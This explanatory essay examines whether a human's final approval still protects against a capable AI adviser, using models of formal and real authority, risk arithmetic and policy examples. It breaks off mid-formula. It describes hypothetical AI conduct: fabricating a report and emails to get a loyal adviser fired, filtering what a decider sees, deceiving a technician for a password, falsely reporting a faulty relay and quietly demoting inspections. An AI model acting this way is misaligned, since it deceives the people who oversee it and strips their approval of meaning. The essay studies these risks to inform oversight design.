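# How far a human's final say still protects against AI influence

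## What a final human decision is, and how an AI can influence it

A final human decision is an arrangement in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system may analyse, draft and recommend, but an action goes ahead only if a person, the approver, consents to it. People often call this keeping a "human in the loop". The approver often relies on analysis from the same AI that needs the consent, which can weaken this safeguard because the approver may end up agreeing to whatever the AI has prepared.

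*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Suppose a company's managers spend three months on the annual report, and the board first sees it at the meeting that has to approve it. The directors hold the formal authority, since the report cannot go out without their approval. But they have no time to check the accounts and no other version to compare, so they sign, and in effect the managers have decided what the report contains. The paper mentions such directors in a footnote, along with the outside examiner who first sees a thesis when it is already finished. Both are rubber-stamping, which means approving a proposal without independent knowledge of whether it is good.

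Signing off on a subordinate's proposal can even be sensible. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss can always overrule a subordinate but holds back when the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly similar things, because an uninformed choice might well be worse. They see the same pattern at every level of a firm. Shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and executives often approve the divisions' projects with little scrutiny.

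### Why people want to keep the authority from AI

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in their conceptual study *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that recommending an action and executing it are different responsibilities. Letting an AI act directly can change how fast the consequences arrive, how far they spread and whether anyone can reverse them. It also removes a chance for someone to check the action first. This matters most where errors are large and hard to undo. Nobody can reverse a nuclear strike. Infrastructure systems depend on one another, so a local failure can spread, and financial algorithms can amplify market instability before anyone understands what is happening.

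In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in China made proposals along these lines in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang asked for explicit red lines against AI deciding by itself whether to use nuclear weapons, and for protections around energy, finance and healthcare. They worry that an AI could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under an attacker's control, and that the country under attack might have minutes to work out whether its rival had ordered it.

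US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). China's account of the meeting contains nearly the same sentence (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima*, 2024). China's state news agency added that humans, "instead of AI", should have this control (Xinhua, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

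The two readouts match, and neither defines human control or provides a way to check it. The sentence gives a human the formal authority to decide whether to use the weapons, but it leaves open whether software may filter the warning data, rank the options or draft the briefing that the human reads. That gap matters in practice because both countries appear to be integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems. The Straits Times cites Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who noted signs of this while calling the 2024 statement an important point of agreement.

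Two years later the language had become broader and, on one reading, weaker. Xi met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Involvement is a weaker requirement than control, since an officer who presses a key because a screen recommends it is still involved. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed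 to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Jiang had asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because, without one, the two countries could use identical words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy.

### The objection that an AI can steer whoever decides

Even if both countries agreed on a definition and kept to it, an AI that can steer the person who holds the authority may have little need to hold it itself. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, makes this objection through a story about a busy politician. The politician's AI adviser falsely reports that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining the politician. Over the following month, the claim seems to gather support. The chief of staff remarks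 that the human adviser has hardly been at work. A think tank report, which the AI fabricated, describes years of misguided foreign-policy advice. Emails from constituents, some real and some synthetic, pile up about an issue the human adviser said to ignore. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI gives the weakest counterarguments it can find.

The politician also remembers rejecting the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, after which the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. So the politician listens to the AI this time. If the human adviser is fired, the decision will formally be the politician's own.

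The author of this thought experiment deliberately chose hard conditions. The AI outperforms people at every task they can do remotely, it tries hard to plant particular falsehoods, and nobody has taken countermeasures. The author expects such an AI to get most people to do something slightly crazy, but does not claim that it could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3, and doubts that it would need to.

One commenter on the post expects AI to have roughly the same effect on politicians as technical advisers with slanted views, who may, for example, exaggerate the threats from their own field. Politicians have always had such advisers, whose influence has been real but has not proved deadly to democracies. The commenter makes an exception for the case where events become so hard to follow that deciders have to defer on nearly everything. The author replies that a human adviser could rarely reach many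 deciders at once, and that the deciders still did most of the important thinking about whether to believe what they heard. An AI that summarises the documents, screens the messages and has a long record of being right takes over much of that thinking, so it might not need to be especially persuasive.

The two are closer than they first appear, because both see deference as the danger. The commenter suggests calling the problem a temptation to defer rather than persuasion. If that is right, an AI's influence on the decision depends partly on how well it argues and partly on how much the approver can still find out and think through without it.

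### Four routes of influence

"Steering" lumps together several different things, and a right of approval is not equally useful against all of them.

The simplest way is open advice. The AI recommends an action and gives its reasons, and the approver can examine both. Open advice can cause harm even when nobody intends it. Sienicki and Sienicki give the case of a well-meaning user who follows an erroneous recommendation. Another commenter under the LessWrong post gives an example from Britain, where police banned Israeli fans from attending a football match. According to the commenter, the decision cited evidence that an AI had made up, including an earlier visit to Britain by the Israeli team that never took place. The police had formal authority throughout but did not catch the error.

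An AI can also influence a decision by selecting what the approver sees. It can put one report first, leave another out, or summarise an opponent's case ungenerously. Every sentence that reaches the approver may be true, so fact-checking may find nothing wrong, and the approver has to know or guess what is missing. The LessWrong author suspects that much persuasion works this way, by highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest, but admits to not having justified the point strongly.

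An AI can also deceive or pressure the approver. The fabricated think tank report is one example, and an invented deadline or a threat would be another. Security specialists use the term social engineering for deceiving or pressuring someone into giving access or approval. Unlike selection, deception gives the approver false information, which a check can in principle expose. But the LessWrong author expects faking to get easier as people verify less and less of the AI's work.

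An AI can also act without permission. It carries out the act without trying to win anyone's consent, using technical access that exceeds its authorisation, such as an account with more rights than its task requires.

A right of approval can limit harm from open advice, selection and deception, because a person who may refuse still has to approve. It does nothing about action without permission unless technical barriers hold. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that written restrictions work only when organisational procedures and technical controls enforce them. A rule that every large payment needs a signature does little if the AI's account can send the money unsigned. An AI might also use one route to open another, for example by deceiving a technician into handing over a password that lets it act without anyone's approval.

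### What the approval is worth

Residual protection is how much less harm occurs when a human must approve an AI's actions than when the same AI acts directly. An approver who often makes mistakes can still be a good deal better than no approver, so evidence of those mistakes does not show that approvers are useless.

For a single decision, let *a* be the probability that the AI attempts a harmful act, and let *q* be the probability that the approver wrongly consents when it does. If the AI can act directly and its attempts succeed, the risk of harm is *a*. If it needs approval and respects a refusal, the risk is *a* × *q*. The residual protection is the difference between these two risks, which is zero when *q* = 1. If *a* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.3, the risk falls from 0.1 to 0.03. The residual protection is then 0.07, so even this fallible approver removes 70 per cent of the risk.

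*q* is the share of harmful proposals that the approver accepts. An organisation can most easily count the share of all proposals accepted, but two approvers can match on that figure and have very different values of *q*. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposals are harmful. One approver accepts all 900 harmless proposals and 30 harmful ones. Another accepts 93 per cent of everything without looking, which comes to 837 harmless proposals and 93 harmful ones. Both approve 930 proposals, but *q* is 0.3 for the first and 0.93 for the second, who lets through more than three times as many harmful proposals.

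The formula also assumes that a refusal always prevents the harm. Let *r* be the probability that it doesn't, because the AI asks again, finds a more willing approver or goes ahead without permission. The risk is then *a* × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *r*). With the same numbers as before and *r* = 0.2, it is 0.044 instead of 0.03. If the AI may ask the same approver twice more, with an independent 0.3 chance of success each time, *r* is 0.51 and the risk is about 0.066, more than double the original 0.03. Real attempts would hardly be independent, because a refusal might put the approver on guard or show the AI which argument failed. A refusal might also prompt an investigation that stops the AI from trying anything further, a benefit that a calculation about one decision leaves out.

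Another simplification is to treat *a* as fixed when the rules change. An AI that expects a refusal might attempt fewer harmful acts, and one that can always present a bad proposal as an honest mistake might attempt more.

The arithmetic is uncontroversial, but people disagree about how large *q* is when the AI is a capable and trusted adviser, and about what happens after a refusal. Some hold that the final say still protects, because even a persuadable approver slows the AI down and exposes it to refusal and discovery in a way that direct action might not. Others hold that it no longer protects, because an adviser who knows far more than the approver and has earned the approver's trust can push *q* close to 1. A third view is that it protects only under certain conditions. Sienicki and Sienicki, for example, say that reviewers need adequate information, competence, time and a practical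 ability to refuse, and that routine approval without real scrutiny offers limited protection.

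## The case that the final say still protects

People who defend the final say can accept that approvers make mistakes and that a capable AI will fool some of them. They claim only that an AI that has to ask for approval faces obstacles it would not face if it could act directly, and that these obstacles help even when the approver is not especially wise.

### A relay at a substation

An electricity company uses an AI adviser to monitor its network. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, the AI recommends switching off a protection relay, a device that disconnects a transformer within a fraction of a second when the current becomes dangerous. It wrongly reports that the relay is faulty and keeps cutting off customers for no reason. If a short circuit happens while the relay is off, the transformer could burn out and leave a town without power for weeks. The example works whether the AI has misread its data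 or is pursuing a goal of its own.

The AI's account cannot switch off the relay, though the AI could do it within a second if it had control. To switch it off, the company requires signatures from the shift engineer, who is on duty, and a manager, who starts work at eight.

The most obvious gain is time, because the relay stays on for six hours whatever the engineer thinks of the request. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a proposed design for software that governs companies' AI agents, gives restarting a safety-critical industrial process as an example of an action that should wait for a human. Under this design, the action continues if the human approves it and ends if the human rejects it. If nobody answers in time, the software ends the request or keeps it on hold. During those six hours, a technician might visit the substation, or readings from a neighbouring relay might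 contradict the AI's report.

If the relay really was faulty, waiting would let it keep cutting off customers until eight. Sienicki and Sienicki want stronger authorisation for actions with greater potential consequences, but add that designers have to account for urgency and the harm delay could cause.

The AI also has to put its request and its reasons into words. A screen that shows only "Allow this action?" would waste this advantage. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares such a prompt to what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program with legitimate powers that someone tricks into misusing them. An engineer who clicks "yes" without seeing what powers she is lending is in the same position. A better form would specify the relay, how long it should stay off, the evidence for the request and what will protect the transformer in the meantime. If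 the AI claims that the relay tripped three times this month without cause, the engineer can check that against the relay's log. The wording also limits what she has agreed to. If she approved four hours and the relay is still off in the fifth, anyone who reads the form can see that something is wrong.

Once both people have signed, the company has a record with their names on it. According to *Authorization Architectures*, people who contest an action need to reconstruct who authorised what, on what basis, and which content influenced the decision. The record can also change behaviour before anything goes wrong. The engineer knows investigators will ask why she signed, so she has a good reason to phone the substation first. If the transformer burns out anyway, the company can search for other requests that used the same false reasoning and cut the AI off from its other control rooms. An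 AI that acts directly would normally leave a log too, but the log might show only that the relay went off at 2 a.m., with no reason given and no one who had to vouch for it.

Finally, the AI has to persuade the manager, who may know that a crew tested the relay on Friday. An argument that worked on a tired engineer at night may not work on him at eight in the morning, and if the AI gives the two of them different reasons, they can compare notes. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a single approval can leave a consequential action dependent on one fallible judgment. They think extra checks help when the checks would fail in different ways, but that having more of them provides little assurance by itself. If the manager signs because the engineer did, his approval adds very little protection.

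Requiring two signatures and a waiting period can stop harmful requests even when neither signer is a good judge. Suppose the AI makes 100 harmful requests, and an engineer and then a manager each approve four out of five of those they see. The engineer signs 80, and the manager signs 64 of those. While the forms wait, new information leads someone to cancel another 6, so 58 requests go through and 42 fail.

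### What the argument needs

The general argument compares an AI that needs human approval for some harmful acts with the same AI without that requirement. When approval is required, approvers refuse some of these acts, or the wait gives people time to discover the problem. Requests also leave traces that people can use to stop later attempts. So the AI does less harm when it has to ask.

In the earlier notation, with *a* for a harmful attempt, *q* for wrongful consent and *r* for a refusal that fails, the residual protection is

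*a* × (1 − *q*) × (1 − *r*).

This is above zero whenever the AI attempts some harmful actions, the approver refuses some of them, and some of those refusals hold, even if *q* is high.

The traces that requests leave can protect even if the approver never refuses. Suppose an AI keeps making harmful requests until someone notices the pattern and disconnects it, and each request has a one-in-five chance of exposing it. It will be disconnected after five requests on average, so an approver who signs everything will let through about five harmful acts. If the same AI could act directly and each act had only a one-in-twenty chance of exposing it, the average would be twenty acts. This protection depends on requests being easier to notice than direct acts, and it doesn't help if the first act is catastrophic.

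The argument is therefore hard to defeat outright. A critic would have to show that approvers practically never refuse or that their refusals never hold, and also that neither the delay nor the records lead anyone to stop the AI. But the defender has proved only that approval gives some protection, which may not be worth much. If *q* is 0.99 and half of all refusals fail, approval removes half of one per cent of the risk. The comparison also assumes that the AI does the same job under both sets of rules. A company that gives its AI more dangerous work because someone signs off on it could easily add more risk than the approval removes.

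Companies can measure part of this by planting deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many the staff override. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which proposes what leading AI developers should disclose about handing decisions to AI agents, suggests this test. The electricity company could occasionally queue a fake request to disable a working relay. If the engineer signs every one, the company should not rely on her to refuse bad requests. That result would fit the paper's warning that formal human authorisation may not guarantee a human decision.

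### The comparison with human advisers

Defenders can also appeal to history. In the early-2026 discussion under *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, one commenter compared AIs to slanted human advisers. In the commenter's view, politicians trust such advisers too much or too little, yet democracies have survived.

The commenter does not explain why they survived, but the relay example suggests part of an answer. Suppose a defence official exaggerates a threat to get new aircraft. The official still has to write the case down, wait for the budget and get past a finance ministry that would rather spend the money elsewhere. Governments do buy aircraft they don't need, but the official cannot order them alone. The commenter asked Cody Rushing, who wrote the post, what catastrophic thing an AI could convince people of that ordinary human advisers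 would not already have.

The commenter held this view with low confidence and did not apply it to cases where decision-makers have to defer on nearly everything. That would happen if they could no longer understand what is going on, even with advisers arguing against one another, and the simple default actions became catastrophic.

At the substation, the engineer can check by reading a log, and if she refuses, the relay stays on, which is safe. If instead the whole grid were failing and the AI called for cutting power to half the city within thirty seconds, she would have no time to check, and refusing might cause a wider blackout. She would still have every right to refuse, but that right would protect much less because doing nothing would no longer be safe.

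The risk also depends on how capable the AI is. The commenter would be surprised if AI persuasion became a big problem unless the AIs were superintelligent at persuading or at making decisions, but agreed that people would probably be strongly tempted to defer to AIs as capable as those in Rushing's post. So the comparison with human advisers is much less reassuring about those AIs than about somewhat weaker ones.

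### Institutions and human control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for institutions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, while people and organisations stay in control of it. In their view, "existing institutional controls around consequential decisions", such as financial controls and safety regulations, give several layers of protection against a catastrophically misaligned AI, one that acts against the intentions of its developer or user. They also think an AI would have to perform reliably in less critical work before anyone gave it access to consequential decisions. An AI that took its instructions too literally would fail at that stage.

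But Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a human to approve everything. They call that an extreme form of oversight that removes much of the benefit of automation in most situations. The human then approves actions without really reviewing them, or a less safe competitor wins. *Authorization Architectures* similarly warns that too many prompts produce mechanical approval, while too few may mean that a person hears about an action only after an irreversible step. Nobody has worked out the right number. The case for the final say is therefore more convincing for a short list of important decisions than for everything an AI does.

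For the rest, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend other forms of control: auditing and monitoring, giving a system only the access its task requires, and making its actions reversible. They also recommend fail-safes, which return a system to a safe state when something malfunctions. At the electricity company, the AI has to ask only because its access is limited. A fail-safe could switch the relay back on after four hours even if everyone forgot about it.

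They also answer the worry that people are too slow. In the few tasks that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers leave the fast part to narrow automatic tools while humans keep control of the overall system. The protection relay is one such tool. It reacts faster than any engineer could, but engineers usually have hours to decide whether to disable it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They complain that participants in tests of AI persuasion often lose nothing, or only something small such as a £20 bonus that goes to charity. If they are right that the stakes matter, requiring a signature helps, because signing the AI's form could end the engineer's career, while agreeing with it in conversation risks nothing. If they are wrong, *q* will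 be higher, and the case will have to depend more on delay and on the records.

They exclude military AI from their argument, so it doesn't directly support hopes about human control of nuclear weapons. They also assume that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI's help. The commenter's comparison with human advisers becomes doubtful at about the point where that assumption fails.

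### Which harms the argument covers

The final say works best against harms that require a distinct, visible act. *A Unified Policy Architecture* gives several examples besides the industrial process, including permanently blocking a bank account, making a high-value payment and sending sensitive information outside an organisation. In each case, someone can prevent the harm by withholding approval before the act.

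However, someone first has to put the act on the list of those that need human approval. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* finds it unclear which consequential decisions the leading AI companies are committed to reserving for humans. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is considering "human review and approval of certain decisions" as AI agents take over more of its research, but has not announced which ones.

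Harm that builds up through many small shifts is much harder to stop this way. Suppose the AI never asks to disable the relay. Each morning it ranks the company's maintenance jobs, and a supervisor approves the list. Whenever the relay's inspection comes near the top, the AI moves it down a few places, always for a plausible reason. The relay goes untested for two years and then fails in a storm. Every list the supervisor approved looked reasonable. When the commenter asked for a concrete catastrophe, Rushing had no particular one in mind and pointed to decisions that might be catastrophic only in combination.

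Harms like these are also hard to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where investigators can link a harm to a faulty product fairly easily, with social media, where people blame recommendation algorithms for many social ills but the research remains contested. They cite the researcher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as an open AI takeover, and accumulative risks, in which smaller harms gradually weaken political and economic structures. They think that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, gradual harms such as the erosion of social trust and the concentration of power will matter far more than catastrophic ones. Their reassurance about institutional controls therefore applies mainly to the catastrophic risks, which worry them less.

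A yearly audit of the maintenance lists might still catch the neglected relay. In that case the records would have protected the company, rather than the supervisor's final say, because the supervisor never had a good reason to refuse any single list.

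## The case that the final say becomes empty

People who think the final say will become empty expect more and more decisions to resemble the maintenance lists at the electricity company. The approver keeps the right to refuse but gradually loses the knowledge, time or motive to use it.

### The adviser who is usually right

Cody Rushing's post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, describes AI persuasion as the result of sustained usefulness rather than a very good sales pitch. In its story about the politician, the AI spends most of its time being useful, including hours helping to repair the damage after the infrastructure bill went wrong. By the time it accuses the longtime adviser of disloyalty, it is sensible for the politician to trust it.

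An AI's lie can get through because it arrives in the same helpful form as hundreds of true claims, some of which were also surprising. Suppose an AI advising a politician makes 1,000 claims in a year and one of them is a lie. If the politician has time to investigate 50 and picks them at random, the lie has a 95 per cent chance of going undetected, even if every investigation is perfect.

The politician could also ask around, but the six other sources that support the accusation in the story all trace back to the AI in some way. Say the politician starts out thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that the adviser is disloyal, and each source is twice as likely to report disloyalty if the adviser is disloyal than if not. Six independent reports would raise the chance to about 77 per cent, but six reports that repeat a single source count as one and raise it only to just under 10 per cent.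 A politician who doesn't know that the sources share an origin will be far too confident in the accusation.

Rushing lists other things that shape belief: what colleagues think, what authorities say, how often people hear a claim, whether the claim benefits them and whether it fits what they already believe. An AI adviser could use nearly all of these, because it also talks to the colleagues and knows the politician well. Active suspicion, combined with the effort to verify claims, is the hardest to overcome, but Rushing expects most officials not to make that effort. Experiments on how well AI persuades strangers are only partly relevant to this argument, which depends heavily on trust that builds over months.

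The adviser knows that the accusation is false and could say so, but the AI filters the politician's messages, and anyone who demands a hearing in person has only their word against a month of evidence. As a precedent, Rushing cites the tobacco executives who kept maintaining that smoking was safe. That example gives the argument less support than it needs, because the executives had a large financial stake in their belief, whereas the politician gains nothing from losing a loyal adviser.

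### Why human advisers may be a poor comparison

Defenders of the final say ask why AI advisers should be worse than slanted human ones, which democracies have survived. Rushing answers partly that a slanted AI could reach more people. A finance ministry can push back against a defence official who exaggerates a threat. But if the ministry's analysts, the parliamentary committee and the journalists who cover it all use the same AI as the official, one slanted assessment could reach everybody who might have challenged it. Rushing accepts that such mass persuasion is harder if copies of the AI have no shared memory, but thinks they could coordinate through shared documents.

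Rushing also argues that the AI takes over much of the thinking that politicians once relied on to check their advisers. A minister who suspects a general of exaggerating may well ask the AI for a second opinion. This helps if the general is the problem, but not if the AI is, because the minister is then relying on the AI to check itself.

The commenter who made the comparison also expected AI developers to restrict what their systems say about the biggest issues, such as whether AIs are misaligned. Rushing agreed, but had no strong view on whether the developers would succeed well enough.

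This argument assumes that governments will give AI such a large role. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the AI model Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon network. He said leading models would "very soon" be on every classified and unclassified network in the department. This shows fast adoption, but putting a model on a network is still some way from letting it decide what the defence secretary reads.

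### Rights that survive on paper

Rushing's scenario depends on an AI that tries to mislead. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI ever tried to take it.

The argument starts from the idea that institutions have served people partly because they needed people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and companies need workers and customers. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott, but also without trying, because an institution that treats people badly enough loses what they supply. A government that orders soldiers to fire on a crowd runs the risk that they will refuse, and that risk is smaller if machines can do the soldiers' work. The nearest existing example is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue and depends less on its citizens.

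Elections and parliaments could continue, and politicians would still pass the laws. But Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, to draft those laws, and even to explain existing law.

A hypothetical country gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies. Each year an AI drafts the budget, with instructions to keep the public finances healthy, and parliament approves it. Educated workers no longer bring in much tax, while power stations for data centres do, so each draft cuts school spending by 3 per cent. The AI follows its instructions throughout, its figures are correct, and it explains the cuts in each draft. Nobody deceives parliament, and no single budget is a disaster, but after twenty years the schools have little more than half their original funding.

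Parliament could vote to restore the money, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the pressures reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from automation can spend some of their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If the government taxes these companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to rely on the state for money when it no longer depends on them.

The evidence for this is thin because there is no known society that did not need its people. Rentier states suggest that a government can become less responsive when it needs its citizens less, but they do not show that votes would stop working in a country with well-established elections. Retired people do little paid work, yet many governments treat them rather well, partly because they vote. A defender of the paper could reply that retired people live among workers whom the state needs and who expect to retire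 themselves. Still, the loss of control would become permanent only if voters failed to notice it, or to agree on a response, until they could no longer reverse it. The paper makes this conceivable but does not show how likely it is.

Requiring human approval might slow the process, since it keeps some people necessary. But a state needs far fewer people to sign decisions than to do the work behind them. Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among their possible remedies, but they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value people forgo by following such rules, the stronger the incentive to get around them.

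### What checking costs

Suppose two insurance companies each use an AI to assess 400 claims a day, and both require an employee to approve every payment. At one company, employees spend fifteen minutes on each claim, which takes 100 hours a day, or thirteen people. At the other, they spend thirty seconds on each, so one person can finish before lunch. Both companies can truthfully tell a regulator that a human approves every payment. If the AI is nearly always right, the second company pays claims faster and more cheaply and makes few visible mistakes, so the first will be tempted to copy it.

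Kulveit and colleagues think that companies with strict human oversight would probably fall well behind those willing to hand over control, perhaps far enough to become uncompetitive. They expect similar pressure on states, especially in defence. Rushing makes the same point about individuals, arguing that people who distrust a very competent AI move more slowly than people who trust it, and lose out to them. The final say can become empty without anyone abolishing it, for example if a manager gives each approver a few more cases every year.

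The argument is most convincing where speed or volume gives a competitive advantage and where mistakes are rare, slow to appear or mainly harm others. It is less convincing for large, infrequent decisions. A company that buys a competitor once in ten years loses little by spending an extra week on the contract. A law could also remove the advantage of careless approval if it applied to every competitor and set a standard for the checking instead of only requiring a signature. Kulveit and colleagues worry that some countries would decline to pass such a law. Competition will therefore probably weaken human approval of routine decisions first, and for those Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly rely on other controls anyway.

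### When a signature makes things worse

A careless approver can be worse than none if the approver's presence leads people to drop a stronger safeguard.

Several critics of military AI worry that a human's final say can become empty. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let its models power fully autonomous weapons, which escalated a dispute with the US Department of Defense. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, grants that the refusal may be ethically valuable, but objects that it seems to treat merely having a human authorise decisions as the central safeguard. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says this gives a false sense of security. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes an older case, in which operators of one machine saw so many harmless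 errors that they got used to restarting it dozens or hundreds of times a day. When it really malfunctioned, one operator restarted it several times and unknowingly delivered repeated overdoses.

Ben Green (2021) makes the argument more fully in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. One of his examples is a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years. The court worried about errors and bias, but let judges consult the tool in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. Green thinks the court should have examined the tool itself more closely.

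He also describes how Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its human operators, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Having a human in charge can therefore reassure people before a failure and provide someone to blame afterwards, both of which make it easier for the people who chose the system to leave it unchanged.

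Suppose an automatic limit at the electricity company stops 80 of every 100 harmful acts, so 20 get through. The company then adds an approver who refuses 70 of every 100. If it keeps the limit, and the limit and the approver fail independently, only 6 harmful acts get through. If it removes the limit because it decides the approver's signature makes it unnecessary, 30 get through, 10 more than if the AI had acted directly with the limit on.

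More generally, let *f* be the share of harmful acts that the other safeguards let through when the AI acts directly, and let *g* be the share they let through once approval is in place. With *a*, *q* and *r* as before, the residual protection is

*a* × (*f* − *g* × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *r*)).

This is negative when *g*/*f* is greater than 1/(*q* + (1 − *q*) × *r*). If refusals always hold and *q* is 0.3, the other safeguards have to let through more than 3.3 times as much harm before approval does more harm than good. If *q* is 0.93, an increase of about 8 per cent is enough. An organisation that relies on a rubber stamp can therefore relax its other safeguards very little before it is worse off.

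There was a similar dispute about guards at nuclear sites. After the attacks of September 2001, Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make a site less secure. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan 2008) lists his three reasons: some errors affect all the guards at once, guards leave the work to one another, and people take more risks because they feel safer. A simulation supported two of the three. But Bunn showed in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that the result depends heavily on the numbers used. In one of Sagan's models, every extra guard takes 15 percentage points off each guard's effectiveness, and a force of six achieves nothing. When Bunn made each guard 15 per cent less effective instead, the force did much better than it ever had in Sagan's version and never collapsed. He concluded that theory alone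 could not settle the question and recommended collecting data from mock attacks.

Approval backfires only if people treat it as a substitute for other safeguards, those safeguards would stop more harm than the approver does, and the organisation would have kept them if the AI acted directly. The last condition is the most doubtful, because a company reckless enough to let an AI control its relays alone might have switched off the limit too. Green's Wisconsin example doesn't meet it either. If the court would otherwise have banned COMPAS, judicial discretion may have done harm by letting the tool in, but defendants wouldn't necessarily be better off if COMPAS sentenced them by itself. Green rejects simply removing human oversight. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that their proposed oversight will work.

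### Steered sometimes, or whenever it matters

These arguments make it quite likely that a capable AI could sometimes steer an approver. The final say is empty only if the AI can do so whenever it matters. To get from "sometimes" to "whenever it matters", Rushing argues that the AI "only needs to succeed occasionally on specific decisions", while people may have to be vigilant all the time. This argument holds if the AI can choose its moment and the approver either can't tell when to check or can check only through sources the AI controls.

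The politician with 1,000 claims and time for 50 investigations can choose which claims to check based on what is at stake. Suppose only 20 of the claims, including the lie, could lead to someone losing their job, and the politician always investigates those in person, starting by talking to the accused. The lie is then certain to be checked, so the AI can no longer rely on it being missed among the other claims. Whether people who check bad advice then reject it is an empirical question.

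The AI could respond by avoiding anything dramatic and asking for several small things instead. If a plan needs five approvals and the approver wrongly grants each with a probability of 0.8, all five go through only about a third of the time. That assumes the decisions are independent, which they wouldn't be if the approver had got into the habit of deferring, and an approver who defers on everything will grant all five.

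A rule about important decisions would not cover the shrinking school budgets, because no single year's cut looks important. In this case the final say becomes empty for a different reason: nobody who could reverse the trend has both the motive and enough support to do so.

One success is enough only if people cannot undo it. Nobody can recall a missile that has already hit its target, but a politician who learns the truth after two months can rehire the adviser and stop trusting the AI. Rushing is less sure that the politician would stop trusting the AI, and thinks they might dismiss the lie as one of the mistakes AIs sometimes make.

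## The view that protection depends on what the decider knows

The two sides disagree about how often a capable AI gets its way. On the conditional view, that depends heavily on the approver. The right to refuse may give strong protection when the approver can find things out without the AI, but very little when they can't. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, apply this to research teams that include AI. They call a human's approval substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the AI or refer the matter to someone else.

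Economists had already worked out much of this for human advisers. Two of their models can be used to calculate the value of a right of refusal and what the decider must know for it to have any value.

### When the right to decide changes the decision

A hospital director is choosing a new patient-record system from dozens of bids. The AI that reads them for her comes from a company with commercial ties to some of the bidders, so the bid it favours is not always the best one for the hospital. The bids all look alike until somebody studies them, and some are so bad that picking one at random would be worse than buying nothing.

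Aghion and Tirole model this kind of situation with a superior, here the director, and a subordinate, here the AI. Each of them either learns what every option is worth or learns nothing. The model uses five quantities:

- *B* is what the superior gains from the option that suits her best.
- *E* is the probability that she finds out for herself what the options are worth.
- *e* is the probability that the subordinate finds out.
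- *α* (alpha) is the share of *B* that she gets, on average, from the subordinate's favourite option. If *α* is 1, the subordinate's favourite is as good for her as her own.
- *g*(*E*) is the time and effort it costs her to reach the probability *E*. It has nothing to do with the *g* of the previous section.

Suppose the director keeps the authority. With probability *E* she is informed and picks the best bid, which brings in *B*. Otherwise she depends on the AI. If the AI is informed, it recommends its favourite, and she signs because *αB* is better than nothing. Her expected payoff is

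*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*).

Now suppose the AI can buy the system itself. It buys its favourite whenever it is informed, and what the director knows matters only when the AI has found nothing. Her payoff becomes

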